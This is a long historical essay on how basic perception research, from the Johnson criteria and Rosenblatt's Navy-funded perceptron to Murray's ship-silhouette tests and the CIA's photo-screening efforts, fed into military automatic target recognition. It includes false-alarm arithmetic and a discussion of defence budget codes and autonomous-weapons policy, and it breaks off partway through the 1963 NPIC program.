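# How basic perception research became automatic target recognition, and what it implies for research on general reasoning

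## What automatic target recognition is, and what counts as basic research

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, typically vehicles, ships and aircraft. The data may come from an ordinary camera, from a thermal imager, which records heat, or from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which makes images through cloud and at night from a moving aircraft or satellite. Armed forces want such software because their sensors collect more imagery than people can look through, and some missiles have to find their target after launch.

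Before software could recognize targets, radar operators in the Second World War learned to tell enemy aircraft apart by the sound of the returning signal. From the 1940s onwards, armed forces and intelligence agencies paid psychologists, engineers and computer scientists to study pattern recognition, the general problem of assigning an input such as an image to one of several classes. Much of that work was not aimed at weapons, but some of it ended up in ATR. The history runs from the perceptron, the learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957, to the AI models in military use in 2026. People have argued since at least the 1960s over whether anyone could have kept the research out of weapons, and much of the argument depends on what they mean by "recognition", "basic research" and "keeping something out".

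### From detecting an object to identifying it

The vocabulary of ATR comes from experiments on human vision. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, studied how sharp an image must be for a person to tell what is in it. He showed observers bar patterns and military targets, and counted how many pairs of bars, one dark and one light, they could just resolve across a target's smallest dimension. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives the number of pairs needed for an even chance of success: one to detect that something of military interest was there, four to recognise its class, such as a tank rather than a jeep, and 6.4 to identify which member of the class it was. On a vehicle whose smallest dimension is 2.4 metres, each pair would be 2.4 metres wide for detection, 60 centimetres for recognition and under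 40 centimetres for identification. Johnson meant the numbers as a rough guide for one Army branch, but they came into wide use, as did his division of the task into detection, recognition and identification.

James Ratches, who spent almost 40 years at the Army's night-vision laboratory, applies the ladder to software in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011). His examples are telling a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, a truck from a tank, and an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers wanted more detail, such as proof that a particular vehicle was the one whose crew had planted a bomb. Radar specialists use fewer levels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "classification" for everything after detection, including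 telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. Whatever the steps are called, a system first detects that something is there, then classifies it, then perhaps identifies the exact type, and each step needs a better image than the one before. Whether to act on the result is a separate decision that a better image cannot settle.

An early program of the 1980s worked roughly as follows. It searched the image for patches that stood out from their surroundings, traced an outline around each one, and measured its features, which are properties that help to tell one thing from another, such as the length of the outline or the ratio of height to length. These measurements made each patch a point in a space with one axis per feature, and examples of known vehicles determined which part of that space counted as "tank". Engineers chose the features by intuition, which was a weakness because the program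 performed much worse when the vehicle or landscape differed from those in its training examples. Later programs compared each patch with stored templates, and neural networks learn their features from examples.

In 1993, Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed what became the classic design for recognising targets in radar images. A quick pre-screening stage discards plain background, a slower stage separates targets from natural clutter such as trees, and a final stage tries to identify what is left. Working in stages is meant to save computing and reduce false alarms.

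### Why false alarms outnumber targets

Two numbers describe how well a system detects targets. The detection rate is the share of real targets it reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets it reports as targets.

Suppose that a program searches a million image tiles, small squares cut from satellite photographs, and that 100 of them contain a target. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 90 of the 100 targets and 9,999 of the other 999,900 tiles. An analyst who opens all 10,089 alarms will find a target in only about 0.9% of them, even though both of the program's rates look respectable.

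The cause is the rarity of targets. Write *p* for the share of tiles that contain a target, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are right = *Dp* / (*Dp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one in ten thousand, nearly all alarms are false. Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift the share of correct alarms only to 0.99%. To make half of the alarms correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. If one tile in ten held a target, 91% of the alarms would be correct with the original two rates. A demonstration in which most pictures contain tanks therefore gives little idea of how a system will perform when few do.

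Designers can trade the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The software scores every candidate and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also produces more false alarms. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, but Ratches warns that each curve holds only for the scenes and targets in the test that produced it. Adding a second stage can work better than changing the threshold if it uses information the earlier stage ignored. In the example, a second stage that kept all 90 real targets and rejected 99 of every 100 false alarms would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

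Army measurements show the same imbalance. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reported tests in which people and ATR systems looked at the same images. False alarms were counted per square degree of the view, since a landscape has no natural number of non-targets. On average the machines detected 69% of the targets and the people 68%, but the machines raised 8.2 false alarms per square degree against 0.23 for the people, 35 times as many, even though the scenes were fairly uncluttered. Once something had been found, machines and people did about equally well at sorting it into three vehicle types. With eight types, the machines were right 29% of the time and the people 59%. Software has improved enormously since the 1990s, so these figures are no guide to what it can do now, but when targets are rare, even a low false-alarm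 rate can still produce more false alarms than detections.

In ground combat, false alarms can be so frequent that the operator switches the system off, Ratches writes, and a crew that fires at a false target gives away its own position. The Army kept developing the technology because, in tests, people working with the software found targets in about a tenth of the time they needed alone.

### Aided recognition, automatic recognition and the decision to attack

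Those people were using aided target recognition. The software marks possible targets, usually by drawing a box on the image, and a person decides whether the identification is correct and what to do about it. Photo-interpreters, who read aerial and satellite photographs for intelligence, can use it the same way a tank gunner does, but with more time to think.

In fully automatic recognition, no person checks the result. Ratches, Walters and colleagues gave the example of a missile that locks on to its target only after launch, so a person may never see the image it homes in on. In 1997 they considered acceptable fully automatic performance out of reach, and in 2011 Ratches still thought it might never be achieved. Some weapons have reportedly achieved it since. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal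 Just Security, describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets with no operator. Russia deployed it in February 2025.

Recognising a target and deciding to attack it are separate functions, and a weapon can have one without much of the other. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, but it only needs to detect their signal, which is far simpler than interpreting an image. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to strike. Removing that operator might require a change of policy but no new research on recognition.

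American policy restricts autonomy in attacking targets. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also uses the name Department of War) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment, with exceptions for uses such as defending a ship against a sudden mass of incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so a program that names vehicles for an analyst watching video from an unarmed drone needs no such approval, but the same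 program may need it once it guides a weapon. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### Dual use

Automatic target recognition is the task that machine learning researchers generally call object detection and classification. The software is clearly dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) discusses weapons targeting and reconnaissance as background, along with interpreting images for land management, archaeology and disaster response. Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, mention both fishery supervision and national defence. False alarms are a problem for airport baggage scanners too, and the system in *Adaptive Target Recognition* (2018) has a first stage that flags anything remotely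 suspicious and a second that removes most of the mistakes. Ratches, Walters and colleagues compared the soldier to a radiologist, since both have too many images and too little time, and noted that automated screening of Pap smears would be accepted only if it produced very few false positives.

A recogniser is military mostly because of what it has learned to look for. A library of infrared images of foreign tanks, from every angle and in all weathers, has few civilian uses, and armies classify such libraries. Ratches complains that universities with foreign students could not get the images, so ATR developers had to use algorithms trained on civilian cars on American highways, which transferred badly to battle. Ratches nonetheless expected the new techniques to come from universities. On this account, the general method comes from open research, and the military data and the integration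 into a weapon are added later, in secret. Anyone who wants to keep the method from soldiers therefore has to act at a stage when it may not look military.

### Basic and applied research in the US defence budget

Work at that early stage is usually called basic research. The idea that governments should pay for it owes much to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report to the president, Bush argued that such research "creates the fund" on which all practical uses of knowledge depend. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of military grant calls, points out that the Pentagon's Basic Research Office quotes the line on its website. The metaphor suggests that scientists add to the fund without knowing who will use it. Bush expected the armed forces to use it, and the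 research foundation that the report proposed had a division for national defence.

In the US defence budget, basic research has the code 6.1 and applied research the code 6.2. The Department of Defense's *Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation Appropriations* (2012), a chapter of the Pentagon's financial rules, defines both. Basic research is systematic study aimed at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research is study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need", and it stops short of developing any particular system. Under these definitions, a project on how a visual system separates an object from its background could be 6.1. A project on whether the resulting method finds vehicles in infrared images would be 6.2. Fitting the method into a prototype for field tests would be 6.3, advanced technology development. Higher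 codes cover engineering actual weapons and upgrading those already in service.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts research funding (codes 6.1 to 6.3) at $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 13% of the budget for research, development and testing. Upgrades to existing systems received $51.8 billion.

Research done "without specific applications in mind" can still have a military purpose. The same definition ties basic research to "long-term national security needs" and lists detection, tracking and surveillance among the military capabilities that may result from it. The code describes how close a project is to a product, not why the department is funding it, so a psychologist with a 6.1 grant can truthfully say they have no application in mind while the official who signed the grant has several.

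The boundary is not sharp in practice either. The National Academies' *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) found that research managers followed the spirit of the definition and would not refuse 6.1 money to a project with real potential for discovery just because its researchers also had a use in view, though a literal reading would have disqualified it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applied research* entry, applied work "may not be fully distinguishable" from the basic research it grows out of. The budget code is therefore decent evidence of how far along a project was, but poor evidence of whether it would end in a weapon.

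### What it would mean to steer research away from weapons

Steering here means any deliberate attempt to keep research from serving weapons, whether through funding rules, refusal, new institutions, licences or law. People who say steering worked, or could have worked, may have quite different outcomes in mind.

They may mean that the work is never done. This is the strongest claim and the hardest to support, because one laboratory's refusal doesn't show that the work won't be done if another laboratory is free to do it, perhaps with a civilian sponsor, which is usually easy to find for a dual-use method.

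They may mean that the work is done later, or somewhere else. A delay can matter a good deal, but only if lawmakers or the public use the time. Moving the work elsewhere changes who controls the results, but the military may still be able to use them even if it no longer funds the work.

Or they may mean that the research goes ahead and only its military use is restricted. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons is one such restriction, and a licence that forbids military use is another. Developers can also try to impose restrictions by contract: in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Restrictions on use leave the knowledge intact, so their effect depends on whom they bind and for how long.

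Distinguishing these outcomes requires answering the same four questions in every case, from the perceptron onwards. Who paid for the work? What did the researchers want from it, which the budget code may not show? Did it reach military users through a contract, a published paper, free software, or people who changed jobs? Who tried to stop it, how, and what happened to the research afterwards?

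## The perceptron: from the psychology of perception to aerial photographs

Frank Rosenblatt studied psychology at Cornell University, in a department with ties to military aviation. One of its professors, James J. Gibson, had spent the Second World War doing research for the US Army Air Forces, some of it on how airmen recognise aircraft. The problem was urgent because a gunner had at most a few seconds to tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one. Gibson continued some of this military work at Cornell.

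In 1955 Gibson published a paper on aircraft landings with Rosenblatt, then a graduate student, and the mathematician Paul Olum. The Air Force paid for it, according to *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a study of Rosenblatt's life and work. The paper gave a mathematical account of motion perspective, the way the ground appears to stream past someone who is moving. If a plane flies at speed *v*, a point on the ground at distance *d*, seen at an angle *θ* from the direction of flight, drifts across the pilot's view at *v* sin *θ* / *d* radians per second. At 60 metres per second, a point 300 metres away and 30 degrees off the line of flight moves by nearly 6 degrees every second. A point ten times as far away in the same direction moves by about half a degree. The point the plane is heading for does not move at all, so a pilot can tell from the pattern of movement where the plane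 will touch down.

Irwin's *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (2024) begins the history of automatic target recognition with Gibson's wartime studies. Gibson thought that recognising an object depends on a person's sense of their spatial and emotional relation to it. Irwin argues that the wartime studies turned this idea into a category of perception the armed forces could use, the target. A target in this sense is something whose hostile meaning an institution has settled in advance, so that a trained person who recognises it can act without thinking. Irwin sees a contradiction, because the same studies also prepared the way for Gibson's later "ecological" theory of how animals see their everyday surroundings.

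If Irwin is right, recognising a target and deciding to attack it are less separate than the official definitions suggest, because whoever draws up the list of targets has already made part of the decision. That seems true of machines as well as gunners, since someone must choose the class before a program can sort images into "target" and "not target". But the same is true of a program that sorts ripe fruit from unripe, and the argument does not by itself connect Gibson to the perceptron.

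The personal connection between Gibson and Rosenblatt looks fairly thin. Irwin calls Gibson a mentor of Rosenblatt, but Gibson did not sit on his doctoral committee. According to a graduate student who later worked with both men, Rosenblatt came across Gibson and Olum working at a blackboard, helped them with their model and so became an author. The paper is also about movement, not telling objects apart. Working on it certainly gave Rosenblatt early experience of military-sponsored vision research.

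### A brain model with a Navy contract

Rosenblatt finished a doctorate in 1956 on a statistical method for analysing personality questionnaires, and built a small special-purpose computer to process the answers. By then he was a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, about 150 miles from Cornell's campus. The laboratory had built aircraft for the military during the war, and afterwards its funding came mainly from Air Force and Navy contracts.

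Rosenblatt wanted to understand the brain. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) set out three questions: how a living thing detects information about the world, in what form it stores that information, and how the stored information influences recognition and behaviour. He thought physiologists had made real progress only on detection. On storage, some theorists held that the brain keeps coded copies of what it has seen and recognises a thing by comparing it with the copies. Rosenblatt sided with those who thought that the brain keeps no copies, and that learning changes the connections between nerve cells so that a familiar sight sets off the right response directly. The perceptron was a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" for working out whether this could succeed.

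In a proposal to his employers, which Dobson and Mosteirin date to 3 April 1957, he promised much more. He offered a pilot machine within about eighteen months that would learn to recognise ordinary visual patterns. He predicted that such devices would eventually form concepts, translate between languages, reason inductively and perform the "collocation of military intelligence", meaning gathering and arranging intelligence material. The project was called PARA, for Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton.

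The US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which had funded much university science since the war, took on the project in July 1957, after the laboratory had run it as internal research for more than a year. Press reports put ONR's spending at $40,000 for 1958, with $100,000 (about a million dollars in today's money) planned for 1959. A separate ONR contract with the university supported Rosenblatt's own research until 1971. Rosenblatt (1963), in *Collected Technical Papers*, also acknowledges a grant from the civilian National Science Foundation.

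ONR showed the perceptron to reporters at the US Weather Bureau, just outside Washington, on 7 July 1958. Dobson and Mosteirin give the year as 1959, but the newspaper articles they cite are from July 1958, and Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* also dates the demonstration to that month. The machine had not been built yet, so ONR demonstrated a program that simulated it on an IBM 704 computer. The program received about 100 squares, each on either the left or the right of a rectangular field. It learned the difference after 30 or 40 examples and was 97% consistent over 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported predictions that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly.

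Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had contributed to its claims. One newspaper described a system able to perceive and identify things without human training or control, which Dobson and Mosteirin treat as a reporter's mistake. Rosenblatt (1958) had written almost the same sentence in the laboratory's own magazine that summer. He was thinking of a version of the perceptron whose memory fades with time. He had a theorem that this version would sort its surroundings into classes without a teacher, but he had no working model of it.

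The same article mentions types of aircraft among the patterns a perceptron could learn to tell apart. It suggests uses in translation, library research, automatic pilots and space exploration, though it warns that practical applications would not come soon. A biographical note adds that Rosenblatt had contributed to the design of weapon control systems. So he had applications in mind himself, as his sponsor did.

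In the preface to his book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) later insisted that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Dobson and Mosteirin think he was mostly defending himself, after other scientists had attacked the publicity and the early claims about the perceptron. He was describing only his own aims, and in the same passage he told inventors of pattern-recognition machines that they could freely apply his principles wherever they were useful. Military money does not appear to have bothered him in these years, since he worked closely with ONR officials and mentioned military applications in his proposals.

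### How the machine worked

The physical machine, the Mark I Perceptron, had three layers of units, which the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes in detail.

The sensory units, which formed the "retina", were 400 light-sensitive resistors in a 20-by-20 grid, placed where the film would go in a camera. Each one switched on only if enough light fell on it, so the machine could not register shades of grey.

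The retina was connected to 512 association units. Each unit took signals from a small number of retinal points through two kinds of wire. When a point was on, an excitatory wire added 24 volts to the unit's input and an inhibitory wire subtracted 24 volts. The unit switched on if the total passed a threshold the operator had set. With all 512 units in use, each could have at most 15 wires of each kind. A computer program picked the connections at random, because the experimenters did not want to introduce bias and Rosenblatt believed that the wiring of the brain's association areas was largely random too.

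Each association unit then fed one of eight response units. It sent out a voltage between minus 11 and plus 11 volts, and this voltage is what people now call its weight. A small electric motor set the weight by turning a dial. These 512 dials were the machine's entire memory, and they moved slowly, at about a sixteenth of a turn per minute. A response unit added up the weights of those of its association units that were on, and gave the response 1 if the total came out more than a few thousandths of a volt above zero. Otherwise it gave 0. In symbols, with *a* equal to 1 for an association unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, and *w* for its weight, the response is 1 when

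*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ > 0.

The procedure that generally gave the best learning was error correction. The operator showed the machine a pattern and looked at the response. If it was right, nothing changed. If the machine gave 1 where the answer was 0, the motors lowered the weights of the association units that were on at that moment, until the response flipped. If it gave 0 where the answer was 1, they raised them. Units that were off kept their weights. Written as a formula, each correction replaces *w* by

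*w* + *η*(*t* − *r*)*a*,

where *t* is the right response, *r* is the response the machine gave, and *η* (eta) is the size of the step.

In a small example, four association units all start at a weight of 0, and the step is 1. A cross switches on units 1, 2 and 3, and the right response is 1. A circle switches on units 2, 3 and 4, and the right response is 0.

| Pattern | Units on | Total of their weights | Response | Right response | Weights afterwards |
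|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Circle | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Cross | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| Circle | 2, 3, 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | no change |

After two corrections the machine gets both patterns right. Units 2 and 3, which respond to both shapes, now have no influence, and the units that respond to only one shape determine the output. Suppose a cross in a new position switches on only units 1 and 2. The total is 1, so the machine recognises the cross, although it has never been shown one in that position. If instead the original cross lies on a messy background that also switches on unit 4, the total falls to 0 and the machine misses it. With hundreds of units the same effects happen gradually. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have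 a 92% chance of responding correctly to a shape it had seen before and an 85% chance for a new one.

The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that error correction will find weights that give the right response to every training pattern, if such weights exist, after a finite number of corrections. In its usual modern form, the theorem limits the number of corrections to (*R*/*γ*)², where *R* is the length of the longest pattern, written as a vector of ones and zeros, and *γ* (gamma) is the widest margin by which any setting of the weights can separate the two classes. In the example, *R* is √3, because three units are on, and *γ* is 1/√2, so the limit is six corrections, and the procedure needed two.

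The procedure also works on data other than images. Dobson and Mosteirin ran it on four measurements from each of 100 iris flowers of two species, and the weights stopped changing after three passes through the data. But the guarantee applies only when suitable weights exist. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the response units, not the random wiring that fed the association units. If that wiring did not pick up whatever distinguished a ship from the sea, training could not make up for it.

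### Silhouettes of ships and aircraft

In 1959 Rosenblatt moved back to Ithaca to direct a research programme built around his ONR contract. Its reports went to a mailing list of about 100 researchers at defence agencies and other places that ONR funded. His former colleagues in Buffalo kept working on applications, including photo-interpretation.

Albert Murray, an engineer in the Buffalo group, reported the results at a meeting of photographic surveyors in Washington in March 1961. In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, Murray describes the Mark I as a minimal model of part of the brain's visual system that was not designed for this job. He hoped that later machines would search large quantities of mostly uninteresting photographs for one kind of object, easing the load on trained interpreters. ONR also paid for these experiments, under a different contract from the one for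 the Mark I. In less than four years, Navy-funded work in one laboratory and on one machine had gone from a theory of memory to finding ships.

Murray started with letters of the alphabet because an ordinary aerial photograph, reduced to 400 points with no greys, becomes a "hodgepodge of black spots". After training the machine on the letter X, he showed it X and nine other letters, ten times each, always upright and the same size but anywhere in the field of view. It responded to all ten X's, but also to 53 of the 90 other letters, a false-alarm rate of 59%. Some of the mistakes were not ones a person would make. The machine responded to K, which has diagonal strokes like X, only once in ten trials, but to E and O every time. Murray does not explain this, but it probably happened because he had trained the machine only on the target in this early test, so nothing had lowered the weights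 of the units that E and O happened to share with X.

He then switched to simpler shapes, with a cross as the target and a circle, a square, a triangle, a tangle of lines and a scatter of dots as non-targets. False alarms fell to 17%. Showing the machine each pattern four times, in slightly different places, cut them from 27% to 3% in one series of tests. When Murray also trained the machine on a few of the non-targets, and again showed each pattern four times, there were no false alarms in 30 trials.

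The extra training made the machine worse at finding the cross when Murray projected a second pattern on top of it. On a single look, the machine found the cross 65% of the time with the extra training and 93% without it. Murray expected more rounds of training to fix this, but he had not yet tried them. He saw a larger difficulty in the variety of non-targets, since no training set can cover more than a small sample of them. A photo-interpretation machine therefore has to generalise well in what it rejects, and he thought this mattered more for reducing false alarms than recognising the target did.

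The more realistic tests used silhouettes. Murray's group traced objects from aerial photographs, filled in the outlines in black, and copied them onto slides. For the ship, a second projector added clutter, in the form of lines or dots that imitated sunlight glinting on a rough sea. The machine responded to the ship in all 12 trials without clutter and in 20 of 24 (83%) with it. It also responded in 3 of 24 trials (12%) that had clutter but no ship. At that rate, nearly all of its alarms would have been false in a search where ships were rare.

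The aircraft target was a plane parked inside a revetment, an earth bank that shields it from blast. The machine found it in 11 of 12 trials (92%). Its false-alarm rate was 6%, from two responses to a plane without a revetment. It made no mistakes on 12 showings of an empty revetment or on 12 of a group of sheds and trenches. That is impressive for a device with 400 points of vision, but the samples are tiny. Eleven successes in 12 trials are compatible with a true detection rate from about 62% to nearly 100%.

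In the last experiment the target was a tank farm, a group of storage tanks that looks from above like a regular grid of dots. Murray wanted to know whether the machine could learn regular spacing rather than an outline, and to some extent it could. It recognised the full grid in all 20 tests, at various positions and angles, and a fragment of three tanks by six in 60% of them. A light background of dots made no difference, but a dense background of lines cut the detection rate from 100% to 20%. The likely reason, as in the small example above, is that a busy background switches on association units that have nothing to do with the target and, through the inhibitory wires, switches off others that do. Real landscapes are mostly background, so this result is a better guide than the 92% to how the machine would do on photographs.

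In a footnote, Murray defines "target" as any object, feature or kind of terrain for which the machine should raise an alarm, and adds that it is "not intended as a military term". This is a fair description of the method, since a detector of regular grids would work just as well for orchards, which Murray mentions. But the photographs he chose as examples showed a ship and an airfield with trenches for personnel, and the Navy funded the work. Irwin's argument fits this work better than it fits Gibson and Rosenblatt, because the objects in Murray's examples had military significance despite the footnote.

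Murray's list of next steps reads like a research programme in the psychology of vision. He wanted shades of grey, then ways of finding edges, straight lines, and ribbon-like things such as roads and rivers, and then ways of classifying a scene at several levels at once, as a pattern made up of smaller patterns. People can see a kink in a straight line that is much smaller than the spacing of the receptors in their eyes. Murray thought that explaining how they do it might well solve the problem for machines, or that solving it for machines might explain how people do it. Psychologists and engineers needed the same answer to this question, even if neither cared about the other's field, so a sponsor who supported only the psychologists could not have kept the answer from the engineers.

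### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, mathematicians and AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a book about what machines of this type can and cannot compute. Minsky had attended the same New York high school as Rosenblatt and had built his own learning machine in 1951.

The simplest case concerns two points on the retina, where the machine should respond with 1 if exactly one of them is on and with 0 otherwise. Suppose each point activates its own association unit, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the response is 1 when the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. With neither point on, the total is 0 and the response must be 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. With only one point on, the response must be 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *θ*. With both on, the response must be 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be no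 greater than *θ*. But if *θ* is zero or more, two numbers that are each greater than *θ* add up to more than *θ*, so no weights work.

A third association unit, connected to both points and switching on only when both are lit, solves the problem with weights of 1, 1 and −2. What a perceptron can compute therefore depends on how much of the retina a single association unit can cover. Minsky and Papert proved that to tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that depends on every point of the retina. That unit would have needed 400 connections in the Mark I, which had room for only 30 per unit. They also proved that to tell whether a figure is in one piece, the association units must cover more and more points as the retina grows. Murray had raised a practical version of this problem when he asked how a machine could work out which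 parts of an image belong to the same object.

The proofs hold for perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. They do not rule out learning to recognise a ship's silhouette at one size and one angle, which the Mark I had done, or cover networks that adjust several layers. The book offered only a judgement that extending the work to those networks would probably lead nowhere, and this turned out to be wrong. Rosenblatt had already sketched a way of passing corrections back through several layers in 1962, and had simulated networks of four and five layers based on research into the visual cortex of cats. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical method for training multilayer networks that is still used today.

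Many people later blamed the book for the long decline of research on neural networks. How much it contributed is hard to say, because Rosenblatt's Navy funding ended within two years of its publication, when he opposed the Vietnam War and Cornell's students were protesting against military research. The book came too late to influence the first decisions about using perceptrons to read photographs, because the CIA had started testing the Mark I for that purpose years before.

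## The CIA's and the Army's photo-screening machines, 1960–1967

The CIA took an interest in the perceptron because it had more film than its staff could examine. Between July 1956 and May 1960, U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union 28 times, and after every flight photo-interpreters in Washington worked round the clock. On 18 August 1960 CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, completed its first successful mission. The film from that mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, though in much less detail.

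*Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) reconstructs what the CIA did next from declassified documents. The photo-interpreters worked for Arthur Lundahl, whose group became the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in January 1961. His staff had grown from about 60 to about 225 by 1958, and he estimated that they worked 200,000 hours of overtime in one building. On 5 October 1960 he told the CIA's deputy director for intelligence that he wanted machines that could distinguish man-made from natural features in photographs, and eventually find particular shapes "as a means of target recognition". He moved part of his 1961 budget to fund the first work. He had not yet chosen a technique, and his objectives do not name one.

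The Cuban missile crisis made the shortage worse. In less than 25 days in October and November 1962, American aircraft flew 168 low-level missions over sites the interpreters already knew. Much of the interpreters' work was confirming that nothing had changed since the last flight. This was useful intelligence, but it took up highly trained people's time.

### The CIA considers taking over from the Navy

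On 11 March 1963 Lundahl asked John Cain, who ran research and development at NPIC, whether the perceptron was "something we want to support". The Navy was about to stop paying the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo for its photo-interpretation work, though it kept funding Frank Rosenblatt's research at Cornell University. Cain had already arranged a briefing for 19 March. Three days later his staff saw a rival machine, Conflex I, short for "conditioned reflex computer". A small company in Falls Church, Virginia, had built it after an Air Force study that began in late 1960.

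The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (2 April 1963) described Cornell's perceptron work as thorough and fundamental but likely to be slow in producing anything usable. Conflex was apparently a derivative of the perceptron, and its designers seemed more likely to deliver a practical device soon. The report nevertheless recommended supporting the Cornell project, which the Navy was dropping and which would end in June. It asked for more investigation before NPIC decided on Conflex, which the Air Force was already funding.

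O'Connor concludes that NPIC then spent four years trying to turn the perceptron into a tool for its interpreters. The evidence for the early part of that period is good. According to a trip report of April 1963, NPIC staff asked the Air Force's research centre at Rome, New York, whether they should fund the perceptron, and noted that the centre's own target-recognition work had grown out of it. The evidence that NPIC went on to pay Cornell is weaker, and consists mainly of a bundle of the laboratory's papers in NPIC's files. The papers show that NPIC followed the work closely, but not that it had a contract with the laboratory.

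### From a photograph to a silhouette

Those papers describe the Buffalo group's work since Albert Murray's experiments with ships and aircraft, for which he had traced silhouettes by hand. By 1962 the group wanted a computer to produce the silhouettes from real photographs, because a perceptron could already classify a clean one. The harder problem was segmentation, deciding where an object begins and ends when it touches its neighbours, lies in their shadow or has no clear outline.

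Their program ran on an IBM 704 computer and worked in four steps. First, a modified fax machine scanned the photograph into the computer, sampling it every fiftieth of an inch and recording the brightness at each point as one of 16 levels.

The program then detected objects by comparing each point with its surroundings. It drew a square frame around the point, and worked out the average brightness *m* of the points on the frame and their standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how much they varied. A point with brightness *A* counted as part of an object if

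|*A* − *m*| ≥ max(1, 2*σ*).

For example, if brightness in the frame averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the point counted if its brightness was 8 or more, or 4 or less. On a patchy background the standard deviation was larger, so a point had to differ more from the average. The size of the frame mattered too. On one test photograph, a frame 16 points wide reproduced a group of buildings well, while a frame of 8 broke them into pieces and a frame of 32 ran them together. A ramp for launching seaplanes showed up only with the largest frame. The group therefore planned to run several sizes at once and assumed that the recogniser would reject the distorted versions.

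In the third step the program cut out each connected blob, moved its centre of gravity to the middle of a new frame, turned the blob until its long axis was vertical, and enlarged or shrank it to a fixed size. Enlargement could create false objects. In one test it made a few stray points look like a building. The program recorded how much it had enlarged each blob so that the recogniser could reject such cases.

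Only the fourth step used a perceptron, which classified the silhouette. A further stage would combine the results, for example to identify an airfield from aircraft near a runway and a group of buildings.

In a recognition test on artificial silhouettes, the system correctly classified 444 of 450 objects (98.7%). The classes included two Soviet airliners, an American fighter, ships, buildings and "tanks", which were probably storage tanks, since the paper elsewhere lists those among its typical blobs. The system also mistook 8 of 270 other shapes for one of the objects, a false-alarm rate of 3%. These figures don't measure how well the earlier steps worked, because the group drew the silhouettes to look like what the program was supposed to produce. The group had not yet measured how well the program detected objects in photographs, which the paper calls by far the most difficult part.

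### Why the images had to be standardised

The CIA's *National Photographic Interpretation Center Technical Development Program* (1963), which Cain signed in June, made automatic recognition a priority. Most of its pages cover better microscopes, film dryers and measuring instruments. The section on recognition argues that such aids had reached a "performance plateau", because the constraint was now the number of people available to look at film that mostly showed nothing new. Cain's modest first goal was a machine that would go through large quantities of film and pick out the frames likely to be worth a person's time.

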